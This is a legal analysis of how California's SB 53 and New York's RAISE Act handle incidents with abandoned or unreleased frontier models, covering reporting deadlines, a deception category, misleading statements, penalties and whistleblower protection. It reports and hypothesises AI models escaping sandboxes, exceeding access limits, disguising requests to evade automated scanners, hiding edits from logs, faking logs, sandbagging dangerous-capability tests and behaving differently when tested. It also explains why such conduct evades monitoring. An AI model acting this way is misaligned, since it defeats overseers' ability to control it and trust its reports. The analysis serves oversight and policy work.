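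Suppose both laws cover an abandoned model, and engineers discover on 1 March 2027 that it has escaped. On 4 March they learn that someone changed a heating plant's settings during the escape and that a worker was burned. On 10 March they confirm that the model was responsible. New York's deadline is probably 7 March, because the engineers had good reason to suspect the model by 4 March. SB 53 doesn't specify how certain a company must be before it has discovered an incident, so California's deadline could be 19 March, counting from 4 March, or 25 March, counting from the confirmation.

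The trade groups objected in 2025 that a company may not know all the facts within 15 days. California's law partly addresses this by letting the company amend its report later and requiring only four things in the initial one: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the event was associated with internal use. New York also allows amended reports, which matters more there because the deadline is much shorter.

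In both states, a developer must alert the police or another appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, this alert doesn't replace the report to California's OES, which is due within 15 days.

The 24-hour rule has a serious gap because it applies only when a *critical safety incident* poses the danger, and the three categories discussed here all require that harm has already occurred. Suppose a thief steals an abandoned model that can help design a pathogen, then announces a plan to release a pathogen tomorrow. Neither the theft nor the threat has hurt anyone, so the rule apparently doesn't require the company to call the police. Other laws might require it to, and most companies would presumably call anyway.

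The gap seems to be a side effect of narrowing the bill. When the committee proposed the 24-hour rule in July, weight theft was reportable by itself, so the rule would have applied to this threat. Even after the narrowing, the committee gave the example of a developer discovering that its model had helped develop a bioweapon. Under the final definition, that discovery wouldn't be one of the three harm-based incidents, because the weapon would first have to hurt someone.

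### Who can see the reports

Both states exempt incident reports from their public-records laws, so journalists and researchers can't use those laws to obtain them. The California Legislature explained that the reports might contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. The exemption doesn't prevent a company from announcing an incident.

Other officials may see the reports. In California, OES or the attorney general may send them to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or state agencies, after strongly considering risks to trade secrets and security. In New York, the DFS office may share them on the same terms as internal-use summaries.

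Members of the public can also report incidents. They rarely see an unreleased model, but they may see its effects. For example, a hospital might notice an attack on its network and later learn that an AI company's test caused it. Both states must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public.

The federal government could also become the main recipient of incident reports. Both laws allow the state to designate a federal reporting standard that developers may follow instead of the state's, if it is at least substantially equivalent. A federal rule limited to released models should fail that test, because the state duties aren't limited to released models. A developer that chose the federal standard would still have to send copies of its federal reports to New York, but SB 53 doesn't require it to send copies to California.

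The public will probably learn about most incidents, if at all, from the states' annual reports. Beginning on 1 January 2027, California's OES must send the Legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymized and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. SB 53 doesn't require OES to disclose before then how many incident reports it has received, although it could do so voluntarily. The annual report doesn't explicitly have to include a total either, but it would be hard to aggregate the information usefully without one.

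OES could also report how many incidents were associated with internal use, because developers must say whether each incident was. That count would include incidents with released models that staff were using internally, so it wouldn't show how many involved unreleased models. If there were only one or two incidents in a year, OES might have to leave out most of the details to keep the companies anonymous.

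New York's annual reports begin a year later, on 1 January 2028. They must include the same kind of anonymized information, any changes to the law that the DFS office recommends, and anything else the office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. The office could use them to describe near misses that developers report voluntarily, or to propose making such reports mandatory.

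## Deceptive behaviour that subverts a developer's controls

The fourth kind of critical safety incident requires no injury or damage, so it is the kind most likely to involve a model that a company abandons before release. SB 53 defines it in a phrase containing four conditions, which New York's RAISE Act copies. The table gives a narrow and a broad reading of each condition. The narrow readings lead to fewer reports.

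| Condition | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| The model uses deceptive techniques against its developer | It knowingly misleads an employee | It hides or disguises what it is doing from an employee or an automated check |
| It does so to subvert controls or monitoring | It aims to weaken oversight, and the oversight is technical, such as a log or a permission system | It gets around any measure that limits or observes it, including a test, even if it only wants to finish a task |
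| This happens outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" | Deception counts only if it happens outside every kind of test | Deception in a test counts too, unless the company designed the test to draw out deception |
| The manner "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk" | The behavior itself brings a catastrophe closer | The behavior reveals that the risk is greater than the developer thought |

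An incident has to meet all four conditions. The laws define only one of the terms, "catastrophic risk", and no court appears to have interpreted the others.

This category is easy to overlook. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, developers must report only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. In CalMatters' transcript of an August 2026 legislative hearing, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan lists the thresholds for computing, spending, deaths and damage but not deception.

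According to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, a summary of the bill, the categories for stolen weights and loss of control cover only incidents that hurt someone, but the deception category has no such condition. Legislators may have wanted to hear about deception before anyone was hurt, or they may have thought the condition about catastrophic risk was strict enough.

The definition also oddly describes the incident as "a frontier model that uses" these techniques, rather than an occasion on which it uses them. A company might therefore argue that it owes only one report for a model that hid its actions 30 times over several months. But each episode should probably count as an incident, because the reporting form asks for the date of the incident, which makes sense only for an event. A company could presumably describe several incidents in one report.

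### What counts as a deceptive technique

Neither law mentions intent. If deception required knowledge, a company could avoid reporting by maintaining that language models don't know anything. But if any false statement were enough, every error in a model's account of its own work might count. The word "techniques" helps separate deception from error because it suggests a method. A model that loses track of a long task and wrongly reports that it has finished has made a mistake, but it has used a technique if it also invents test results to support the claim.

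Suppose a model in reinforcement learning has to repair a program and run 40 tests on it. It runs 25 and makes up the results of the other 15. This is probably deceptive, but it subverts monitoring only if the training system relies on the model's report instead of running the tests itself. Even then, the episode would rarely demonstrate a greater risk of catastrophe, since the program might be something ordinary, such as a calendar. It would be more serious if the tests were safety tests of the company's next model.

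Deception counts only if the model uses it against its developer, so lying to customers doesn't count by itself. This limit matters less before release, when almost everyone who deals with the model works for the developer. Outside testers are a harder case, but misleading a tester who reports to the developer is a way of misleading the developer.

It is also unclear whether a model can "deceive" software. Much of a developer's oversight consists of programs that scan a model's actions and block some of them. If only people could be deceived, the category would not cover a model that disguised its actions from every automated monitor while no employee was watching. That would be a strange result for a provision about "controls or monitoring", so it seems better to read "deceive" as including software.

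### What it means to subvert controls

The word "to" implies a purpose, though not necessarily the model's final one. A burglar cuts an alarm's wires to defeat the alarm, even though his final goal is to steal jewelry. Similarly, a model can disguise its actions to get past a monitor even if its only final goal is to finish its task. A company could argue that "subvert" suggests hostility to oversight itself. That reading would exclude most of the behavior that OpenAI and Anthropic have described, because their models usually got around controls that were blocking a result.

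A model's deceptive attempt to subvert its developer's controls doesn't have to succeed to count, because the laws define deception by what the model does and why, whereas they define stolen weights and loss of control by their consequences. But a failed attempt may be weaker evidence of catastrophic risk, particularly if an ordinary safeguard stopped it easily.

A test can be a control if its result determines how the company treats the model. Suppose a company requires extra security for any model that scores above 60 percent on questions about making dangerous pathogens. A model that could score 80 percent deliberately scores 35, so the company applies ordinary security. The model has deceived its developer and avoided a safeguard, and the ability it concealed bears directly on one of the listed routes to catastrophe. The company designed the test to measure knowledge, not to draw out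 deception, so the exclusion for evaluations doesn't apply on the broad reading of the category.

This kind of deception may be the clearest reportable incident that could happen entirely within testing. It is also one of the hardest to detect, because a model that withholds correct answers gets the same score as one that can't produce them. Engineers might discover the deception only if the model later answered the same questions correctly in another setting.

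### The exclusion for evaluations

The exclusion applies most clearly to red-team exercises in which testers ask a model to deceive. If testers tell a model to hide a file from the company's monitoring and it succeeds, the company does not have to report it, however skillful the deception. Without the exclusion, companies would have to report the results of their own safety research and might do less of it.

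The exclusion for evaluations applies only to the deception category, so a company must report a loss of control that injures someone during a test. Some journalists have described the exclusion as much wider. KQED wrote that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running when its agents attacked Hugging Face, which was a test of hacking ability. Mission Local wrote that developers must report incidents "that happen outside of an evaluation".

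Even for deception, the exclusion covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deceiving the developer to subvert the developer's own controls. If the Legislature had wanted to exclude every test, it could have stopped after "evaluation". SB 53 also says that the act should be interpreted liberally, which supports reading the exclusion narrowly.

A company's best counterargument is that some tests elicit deception without explicitly asking for it. For example, a hacking test may require a model to evade a simulated bank's monitoring, and the company could say that it expected stealth. But the test calls for evading only the simulated bank's monitoring. If the model also falsifies the logs that the company uses to supervise the test, it has deceived its developer.

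A company might try to widen the exclusion by stating in every test plan that the test also looks for deception. That statement shouldn't be enough, because looking for a behavior is different from designing a test to elicit it. The test should contain something that asks or tempts the model to deceive, such as a goal it can reach only by hiding its actions. Documents from before the test would be the best evidence of what the company designed the test to do.

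Reinforcement learning probably isn't an evaluation in this sense. It involves scoring the model's attempts, but the developer does this to change the model. The exclusion would therefore not cover a model that deceives its developer during an ordinary training task, unless the engineers built that task to provoke deception.

Some models may behave well only when there are signs that someone is watching. This is hardly a deceptive technique by itself, since drivers who slow down near police cars aren't deceiving anyone. The broad reading would still include a model that behaves well in tests so that the company will relax its monitoring, and then misbehaves once the company does. If the company had to report anything, it would usually be the later misbehavior, because that is where the evidence appears.

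The exclusion depends on whether the company designed the situation as a deception test, not on what the model believes. It doesn't apply if a model deceives its supervisors during real work that it mistakes for a test, but it does apply if the model mistakes a deception test for real work.

### Materially increased catastrophic risk

Most episodes of deception probably won't meet this condition, because a model that lies about a spreadsheet, for example, does little to increase the risk of a disaster on the scale the statute describes.

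On the narrow reading, the deception itself has to make a catastrophe more likely, as when a model uses deception to gain access to a chemical plant's controls. The broad reading fits the word "demonstrates" better, because behavior can demonstrate a risk without causing it. If a model secretly disables monitoring across a company's servers, that shows the company's safeguards may not stop the model in a more dangerous situation. The words "in a manner" suggest that the method matters too, since evading several layers of monitoring reveals more than hiding one embarrassing error.

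The laws don't specify the baseline for measuring the increase in risk. It could be the developer's earlier estimate of the risk from this model, or the risk from its previous models. The first makes more sense for a report meant to alert the state to something new, but a developer would prefer the second if its previous model was riskier.

The size of the resulting risk also matters. Suppose safety staff estimate a model's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe at one in ten million, then raise it to one in a million after finding that the model altered its logs. The estimate is ten times higher, but the company could reasonably deny that so small a risk is material. That would be harder to deny if the estimate had risen from one in 10,000 to one in 100. Developers have considerable room for judgment because nobody can estimate such chances very precisely.

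Deception that demonstrated increased risk when it happened still counts as an incident, even if the developer has since switched the model off. Neither law has an exception for risks that the developer has since removed.

### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes an internal model that could work alone for very long periods. OpenAI gave some staff monitored access to the model. It then behaved in ways that OpenAI's existing tests had missed, so the company paused access, added safeguards and restored limited internal use. All the events described took place during OpenAI's own testing and internal use.

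In one episode, OpenAI was testing how efficiently the model could train a small language model. OpenAI told it to post its results only on an internal messaging service, but the benchmark's instructions were to publish them on GitHub. The model followed the benchmark's instructions. After working for about an hour, it found a way around the restrictions on outside access and published its results.

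This was a serious failure of control, but it apparently involved no deception. OpenAI doesn't describe any attempt to hide the publication, and the model had received conflicting instructions. The exclusion for evaluations wouldn't help OpenAI, since the test measured engineering skill, but the episode probably falls outside the deception category anyway, which covers only models that deceive their developers. A model that openly breaks through its restrictions is reportable only if it causes harm of the kind the other categories require.

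In another episode, the model tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions to a problem it had been given. An automated scanner blocked the attempt, so the model disguised what the scanner was looking for and tried again. It told the user, and wrote in its reasoning, that it was doing this to get around the scanner.

OpenAI could argue that the model deceived nobody because it announced its plan to the user. The user was presumably an employee, so in a sense the developer knew. The counterargument is that the disguise worked only because it misled the scanner, which was one of OpenAI's controls. The user also may not have read the message in time, since such models can work for hours without supervision. The counterargument seems slightly better, but "against the frontier developer" is an awkward description of something the model openly told the developer's staff.

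The condition about catastrophic risk is harder to meet. Stealing answers to a problem would not kill anyone. But OpenAI concluded more generally from the episode that such a model can learn the blind spots of an approval system and work around them. A regulator could cite that as evidence of a greater risk that the model would evade control. OpenAI could answer that it had limited the model's access and that a general weakness in approval systems does not amount to a foreseeable billion-dollar loss. OpenAI's account doesn't mention SB 53.

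### Early versions of Claude Mythos Preview

In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic described misconduct by earlier versions of the model. Anthropic had tested these versions extensively internally and shared them with some outside pilot users, then changed how it trained the model. They were, in effect, checkpoints that it abandoned for a better-behaved version. A transparency report on a released model can usually omit this kind of information about such checkpoints.

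In the best-known episode, a simulated user in a test told the model to escape from a secured computer and send a message to the researcher in charge. The model did both, and gained broad internet access in the process. Without being asked, it then posted details of its method on several obscure but public websites. Anthropic noted that the model hadn't gained access to its own weights or the company's internal systems.

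This episode is a weaker example of the deception category than it may appear. The tester had asked for the escape, so escaping wasn't disobedience. Nobody had asked for the posts, and a company would be stretching the exclusion if it claimed the test covered everything the model did afterward. But the posts, which Anthropic called an "effort to demonstrate its success", seem to have been meant to show the result rather than hide it.

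Anthropic's examples of concealment fit the category better, although they are less dramatic:

- A version of the model obtained the exact answer to an estimation question by a prohibited method. It then worked out an answer of its own and reasoned that it should not be too accurate.
- A version found a way to edit files without permission, then kept its changes out of the record of edits.
- A version accepted that an automated block was appropriate, then disguised its next request to get past it. Another automated check stopped it.

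The file case most clearly involves both deception and monitoring, because a record of edits exists so that people can see who changed what. The estimation question is closer to cheating on an exam. The answer was subtly false, since its inaccuracy was meant to hide its source. This subverted a control only if a rule against a particular method counts as a control rather than just an instruction.

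Anthropic is fairly confident that the models were trying to complete users' tasks by unwanted means and had no hidden goal of their own. It doesn't believe any version would try to undermine its safeguards more generally. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* likewise describes the deceptive acts as serving objectives that users had assigned. This would be a good defense on the narrow reading of "to subvert", but it is irrelevant on the broad reading because the models hid their actions from monitoring, whatever their ultimate goal was.

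The system card has evidence for both sides on catastrophic risk. In tests of the models' tendencies and decisions, every version looked less risky than Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model. But Anthropic also wrote that it hadn't known how much risk the early versions posed when it first let employees use them. If the question is whether the behavior revealed more risk than the developer had assumed, that statement comes close to answering it. Anthropic could still say that it meant the risk of leaked files and damaged systems, not mass death, and that it judged the risk "ultimately manageable".

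It isn't publicly known whether either company reported any of these episodes to OES. At the August hearing, Bauer-Kahan asked OES official Jonathan Snow whether the state's portal had received any reports. According to the CalMatters transcript, he did not answer yes or no, but said OES was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on their incidents.

### How a company learns that a model deceived it

A company has to infer deception from evidence such as activity logs, the model's messages and its reasoning trace, the text in which it works through a problem. The trace can be revealing, as when the early Mythos wrote about making its answer less accurate, but a model can act deceptively without writing down why. Logs can also be unreliable. According to Mission Local, METR found that OpenAI's agents faked parts of their activity logs in the Hugging Face episode.

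Anthropic also examined the internal activity of the early Mythos models as they concealed their actions. It found patterns that its researchers associate with concealment, strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion, and concluded that the models were aware of their deception even where their written reasoning was ambiguous. This is useful evidence, but researchers have to interpret each pattern, and a pattern linked to concealment might also appear when a model is only considering concealment. Few people outside the company could check the conclusion without access to the model's internal workings.

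The behavior was rare. Anthropic found that early versions took forbidden actions and tried to conceal them in fewer than one in 100,000 interactions during internal testing. Its automated monitoring detected clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and none in the final version. Anthropic warned that the rate could be higher in settings that offer more opportunity for cover-ups. It counted a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, including careless ones that involved no deception.

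At rates this low, what a company finds depends heavily on how many sessions it checks. If 2 million sessions contain two cover-ups, a company that reviews a random 1 percent of the sessions has only about a 2 percent chance of seeing either one, and could sincerely believe that its model had never deceived anyone. A company that checks every session with an automated monitor might find both, and would then have incidents to consider reporting.

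Tests before internal use don't solve this problem. Anthropic's automated tests did not imitate well the long sessions on networked computers where the worst behavior occurred. OpenAI's tests missed its model's behavior because OpenAI had designed them for models that work for shorter periods.

Models can also recognize that they are being tested. Apollo Research (2026) distinguishes cases where a model mentions the test in its reasoning from cases where it recognizes the test without mentioning it. In the latter, someone reading the reasoning would see no sign that the model was behaving well because of the test. Apollo argues that outside evaluators therefore need deeper access, including to models' internal workings. Without it, Apollo warns, they and governments may soon struggle to make or verify rigorous claims about loss of control, which could undermine the aims of SB 53 and the RAISE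 Act. Apollo's business is evaluating models, so it has an interest in wider access, but Anthropic's experience supports the claim that a model's text may not clearly show its deception.

A model that recognizes deception tests will pass them, and the company may then monitor it less during internal use, where deception is most clearly reportable.

### Who decides whether the conditions are met

In practice, the developer is the first, and often the only, party to decide whether the deception must be reported. It holds the logs, knows what each test was designed to do, and has its own estimate of how dangerous the model is. If it concludes that the deception didn't demonstrate a material increase in catastrophic risk, it files no report, and the state may have no reason to ask questions. SB 53 gives OES no express power to inspect models or logs.

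A court could find that an incident met all four conditions even if the developer had decided otherwise. The exception for reasonable statements made in good faith applies to the ban on misleading statements, not to the duty to report. But the court would have to learn of the incident and then reconstruct what happened, probably with the developer's staff as the main witnesses.

Legislators dropped outside audits from the bill. The audits might have helped, but they would have started only in 2030, according to the California State Assembly analysis. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, says that California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents.

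A company is less likely to keep investigating a model's deceptive behaviour after it abandons the model. If it plans to sell the model, it has a commercial reason to find out why the model deceived its engineers. Once it drops the model, it loses that reason, while a thorough investigation would still cost money, occupy its safety staff and perhaps produce a reportable incident. It might still investigate to avoid repeating the problem in its next model, as Anthropic and OpenAI did when they adjusted their training.

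The evidence can also be lost, because neither law expressly requires a company to keep the logs or weights of an abandoned model. Keeping the weights would not fully replace the logs. To test new safeguards, OpenAI replayed some of the situations in which its model had misbehaved, but it cautioned that the model might not repeat the same actions because of randomness and imperfect reconstruction of the situations. An investigator who reran an abandoned model and saw nothing wrong therefore could not rule out the original incident.

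### Whether a company can put off discovering an incident

California's 15-day reporting period runs from "discovering" the critical safety incident. A company could argue that it discovers an incident only when it decides that all four conditions are met, which would let it postpone the deadline indefinitely by never deciding. A regulator would say that a company discovers an incident when it learns the facts, even if it hasn't decided whether they meet the conditions. This is the better reading, because otherwise companies that investigated less would get more time to report.

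The outcome is harder to predict if the company never learns the facts. SB 53 doesn't include the words "or should have discovered", but courts applying time limits for lawsuits often treat people as having discovered what a reasonable inquiry would have revealed. A California court might do the same under SB 53, especially if managers deliberately stopped an investigation. But it might hesitate to penalize a company for failing to report something that nobody there knew.

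New York's wording partly closes this gap. The 72 hours start when the company learns facts that support a "reasonable belief", even if it hasn't formed that belief itself. Courts usually attribute to a company what its employees learn in their work, so an executive couldn't delay the start by refusing to read an engineer's report. But someone at the company still has to learn the facts, so the company can avoid starting the 72 hours by leaving its logs unread.

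In the hypothetical Heron case, a company withdrew its model Heron on 25 January 2027 after discovering that the model had switched off a program that recorded its actions. Switching off the program may have been open disobedience, but it was deceptive if Heron also filled the gaps in the record with invented entries. In this example, an engineer finds such entries on 26 January, and on 27 January the safety team writes its memo on how Heron could have escaped. If these facts establish an incident, New York's reporting deadline is 30 January and California's is 11 February.

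If nobody writes the memo, New York's deadline could be 29 January, but only if the staff already know enough about what Heron could reach to see the catastrophic risk. In California, the company could more easily argue that it hadn't yet discovered an incident. If the company closes the matter on 25 January without looking for invented entries, it can argue in both states that it knew only that a model had switched off a program.

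A large developer's framework may rule out that last option. A company that commits in its framework to investigating all tampering with its logs must do so even after it abandons the model. Smaller frontier developers have no such commitment. The DFS office could issue rules requiring developers to preserve a withdrawn model's logs and finish such investigations. California would probably need a new statute to require this.

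## What can surface about an abandoned model: misleading statements, penalties and whistleblowers

Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires a company to announce that it has abandoned a model or to explain why. The facts may still come out if the company says something misleading about the model, if an attorney general investigates, or if someone who worked on it reports what they know.

### Silence and half-truths

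Under both laws, a frontier developer may not say anything "materially false or misleading" about the catastrophic risk that its frontier models pose, or about how it manages that risk. A large frontier developer also may not mislead anyone about its compliance with its framework. Statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances are exempt.

A company that says nothing about an abandoned model, or declines to answer a reporter's question, hasn't broken this rule because it has made no statement. But leaving out a fact can make another statement misleading. In the hypothetical Heron case, suppose the company's April summary to New York gives the safety team's January conclusion that an escape was unlikely, and doesn't mention that Heron later switched off the recording program. Everything in the summary is true, but an official reading it would probably assume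 that the company still thought an escape was unlikely.

The company could reply that it supplied the summary of the assessment that the law required. That defense seems weak, because the word "misleading" would add little to "false" if an accurate but incomplete statement could never count as misleading. The company would have avoided the problem by adding one sentence about the recording program.

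### "Our models don't do that"

Suppose a company abandons a model in March 2027 because the model disguised its commands to get past monitoring. In June, an executive tells a conference, "Our models do not try to evade our controls." An attorney general would have to overcome several objections to show that this statement broke the law.

The company might argue the remark wasn't about catastrophic risk. Evading a developer's control is one of the listed routes to catastrophe, but a model can evade a minor control without any foreseeable risk of 50 deaths. The attorney general's case would be stronger if the executive was answering a question about models escaping.

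The company might also say that "our models" meant its products. Many listeners would understand the phrase that way, and the present tense would help the company's case. "No model we have trained has tried to evade our controls" would be plainly false, but a claim about "the models we offer" would probably be safe. If the abandoned checkpoint had used fewer than 10^26 operations, the company could add that it wasn't a "frontier model", so the ban didn't cover false claims about the checkpoint's risks.

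The difference must also be material, a term neither law defines. Courts applying similar rules often ask whether a reasonable person would have considered the fact important. One blocked attempt in a million sessions might not meet that test, but a model repeatedly defeating several layers of monitoring probably would.

An executive who had never heard of the March model might have made the statement in good faith, but the good-faith exception also requires the statement to be reasonable. A claim about all of a company's models is hard to call reasonable if nobody asked the safety team, so a company shouldn't be able to protect itself by keeping its spokespeople ignorant.

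A false claim about the framework would be easier to prove. If a large developer says it completed every assessment its framework required, but it skipped one for the abandoned model, the attorney general doesn't need to show that the model posed a catastrophic risk.

### A commercial excuse

Companies can have several reasons for dropping a model, and cost is an easy one to give. Suppose the company says the March model was too expensive to run, when the real reason was that it might have escaped and attacked a power grid. Dropping the model was then part of managing catastrophic risk, so the false reason arguably misleads people about how the company manages that risk. The company would answer that a statement about cost isn't a statement about risk. The outcome may depend on the setting, because the attorney general's argument is stronger if the company was answering a question about safety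 than if it was explaining its budget to investors.

If a company says it abandoned a model because of the expense, and the model was both expensive and dangerous, that explanation is incomplete rather than false. It could still be misleading if the company would have released the model had it not been dangerous.

The ban on misleading statements doesn't apply if the hidden reason had nothing to do with catastrophic risk. If a company shelved a model because it lied to users about having finished its work, the company could say it shelved the model because of cost without violating SB 53 or the RAISE Act, though it might violate laws that protect consumers or investors.

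### New York's earlier rule on omissions

The 2025 New York text, printed by the New York State Senate, prohibited large developers from knowingly making "false or materially misleading statements or omissions" in or about the documents it required. Because the ban covered omissions, a document that was accurate but left out something important would have been harder to defend. The ban wouldn't have required a company to mention every abandoned model, since an omission still had to be materially misleading.

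That rule was otherwise narrower than the present one. It covered only the required documents and statements about them, so it probably wouldn't have applied to the executive's conference remark or the excuse about cost. The state would also have had to show that the company acted knowingly. The current laws don't mention knowledge, although the good-faith exception gives honest mistakes some protection.

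### Penalties

Only the attorneys general can sue for violations of the duties described so far, and only large frontier developers face the penalties. The amount, up to the maximum, depends on how severe the violation is.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | 2025 New York text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum for a first violation | $1 million | $1 million | $10 million |
| Maximum for each later violation | $1 million | $3 million | $30 million |
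| Maximum for four violations | $4 million | $10 million | $100 million |
| Court orders as well as penalties | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Yes |

A small frontier developer that lies about the catastrophic risk from an abandoned model breaks the law but owes no penalty under it. For a large developer, a $1 million penalty is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue. The total could grow if a court treated each repetition of a misleading claim as a separate violation, a question neither law settles.

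California's attorney general can also use older laws, because SB 53 leaves other remedies in place. The California Attorney General's Office sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the caption of its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance statute. The complaint alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, when it had deliberately left out or removed safeguards. The alleged deception concerns unreleased models, and the Unfair Competition Law doesn't require proof of a catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it.

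The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK. With two named defendants, 200 violations would total $1 million. The state is also seeking court orders and any profits from the alleged misconduct, which could matter much more to OpenAI than the penalties. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit seemed to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. No court has ruled on the allegations.

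### How an attorney general would find out

An attorney general can't challenge a misleading statement about a model without learning that the model exists. State filings may not help much, because California's attorney general has no express right to see internal-use summaries, and a company that decides it had no critical safety incident files no incident report.

A subpoena can reach further, and in the autumn of 2026 Attorney General Rob Bonta served one on OpenAI in an inquiry into cybersecurity incidents involving its models. *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) quotes him as saying that developers must prevent cyberattacks during "model testing and development" as well as after release. His interest therefore included unreleased models from the start.

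But a company can disclose little in response. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* quotes the complaint, via the news site CyberScoop, as saying that OpenAI produced "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and some redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. The lawsuit may reveal more, because the state can now demand documents and sworn testimony through the court.

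Investigators do better with specific requests, because a company can more easily object to a demand for records on every model it has trained than to a demand for one checkpoint's activity logs from one week in March. Usually only an insider could tell them which checkpoint and week to ask about. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta's office has invited anyone with relevant information to come forward.

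### Who can report, and to whom

California already had a general whistleblower law, Section 1102.5 of its Labor Code. It protects any employee from retaliation for reporting what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of law. They can report to a government agency, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The protection also covers reports that a company broke SB 53. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* gives misleading statements and unreported incidents as examples of such violations.

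SB 53 added protection for some reports of danger even when nobody has broken a law. It applies only to a "covered employee", someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The employee can report that the developer's activities pose "a specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. They can report this to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with authority to deal with the problem.

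It isn't clear how many employees are covered. LawAI suggests that it might be only a team that works on catastrophic risks, or a large share of the staff. The broader reading might include an information security engineer, who helps prevent the theft of weights, which can be a critical safety incident.

Tech Policy Press's *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* questions whether a member of Congress is a "federal authority" and whether "Attorney General" means California's or the federal one. The first question is open, but "Attorney General" fairly clearly means California's, because SB 53 requires the same attorney general to report to the California Legislature every year on what employees have disclosed.

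Frontier developers of any size cannot retaliate against covered employees for making these reports, or use a contract or policy to prevent the reports. A confidentiality agreement therefore can't stop a safety researcher from telling the attorney general about an abandoned model if the disclosure otherwise qualifies. Developers must also notify covered employees of their rights.

Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must send anyone who uses it a monthly update on the investigation. Every quarter, they must share the reports and responses with officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. A reporter may find it hard to stay anonymous when the model was abandoned, because perhaps only five people knew what it did. LawAI notes that nothing expressly stops a company from trying to identify the reporter.

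An employee needs only good faith to use SB 53's reporting channel, but needs "reasonable cause" to be protected from retaliation. Someone with a sincere but poorly founded suspicion could therefore use the channel properly, be fired for it, and have no claim under SB 53.

### A researcher and a shelved checkpoint

Suppose a safety researcher in San Francisco tests whether a large developer's models evade monitoring. That work makes her a covered employee on any sensible reading. In March 2027, a checkpoint trained with 1.3×10^26 operations disguises its commands during ordinary internal work and obtains an administrator's password. The company shelves the checkpoint, keeps the weights, and decides it has nothing to report.

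If she reasonably believes this was a critical safety incident, she can tell the attorney general once California's 15-day deadline has passed. She doesn't have to be right that all four conditions of the deception category were met, since even lawyers might disagree about that. She could also tell OES, because the general law covers reports of violations to any government agency. A programmer who saw the same logs would have the same protection.

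Before the deadline, there may be no violation yet, so she would have to rely on the danger itself. Nobody has to have been hurt. She might reasonably believe, for instance, that the weights are on a poorly protected server, and that if a thief copied and ran the model, it could carry out a billion-dollar cyberattack with no meaningful human supervision. A cyberattack that the thief directed would not count as a catastrophic risk, however large. The programmer probably wouldn't be protected for making this report, unless the poor security also broke the company's framework or another law.

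Suppose the checkpoint had used only 7×10^25 operations. On the past-tense reading it isn't a frontier model, so the company doesn't have to file an incident report. But California's whistleblower rules define catastrophic risk and critical safety incident in terms of a "foundation model", with no computing threshold. The researcher can still report a catastrophic danger from the smaller checkpoint, or from a small model the company distilled from a larger one, as long as her employer is a frontier developer.

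The whistleblower's position is weaker if the company deletes the weights and has met all its legal duties. The rule protects reports that the company's activities "pose" a danger, and it is hard to see what danger a deleted model poses. She might argue that the company is using the same training method on its next model. Without such an argument, SB 53 doesn't protect her if she reveals that a model was shelved for deception, even though that may be of great public interest.

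It also does not expressly protect her if she goes to a journalist, even about an imminent danger. What she tells the attorney general is exempt from California's public-records law, and the attorney general's annual reports, which begin on 1 January 2027, contain only anonymized and aggregated information. The public may therefore learn nothing about the checkpoint unless the state takes action.

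If the company fires her, she can sue. She has to show that her report more likely than not contributed to the decision. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard, that it would have fired her anyway for legitimate reasons. She can ask the court for a temporary order in the meantime, and for her lawyers' fees if she wins. According to LawAI, the state's labor commissioner can fine the company only $10,000 per violation, a small sum for a company with over $500 million in revenue.

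### The dispute over who was left out

Earlier drafts of SB 53 protected any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer, according to the San Francisco Public Press. Amendments between 2 and 5 September 2025 limited the new protections to covered employees. Governor Newsom's expert panel had recommended protecting contractors and other third parties too. Margaux Ewen of The Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers, called the narrowing "concerning".

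Sunny Gandhi of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, defended the compromise. He said AI companies feared for their trade secrets, and that if too many people had protection, more of them might use it unfairly. The trade secret concern is less persuasive because SB 53 protects reports to government and inside the company, not disclosures to the press, and those reports are less likely to expose a secret to a competitor.

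The Public Press also says that SB 53 doesn't protect employees who speak up before harm occurs, except when they predict a catastrophe. This understates the law's protection. Incidents that require an injury help define which employees are covered, but they don't limit what those employees can report. Employees can also report a violation that hasn't injured anyone. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, which supported an early draft, makes a better point, that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" to predict enough damage. The employee needs only reasonable cause, not proof, but may still hesitate to risk a career on an estimate of whether 40 or 60 people could die.

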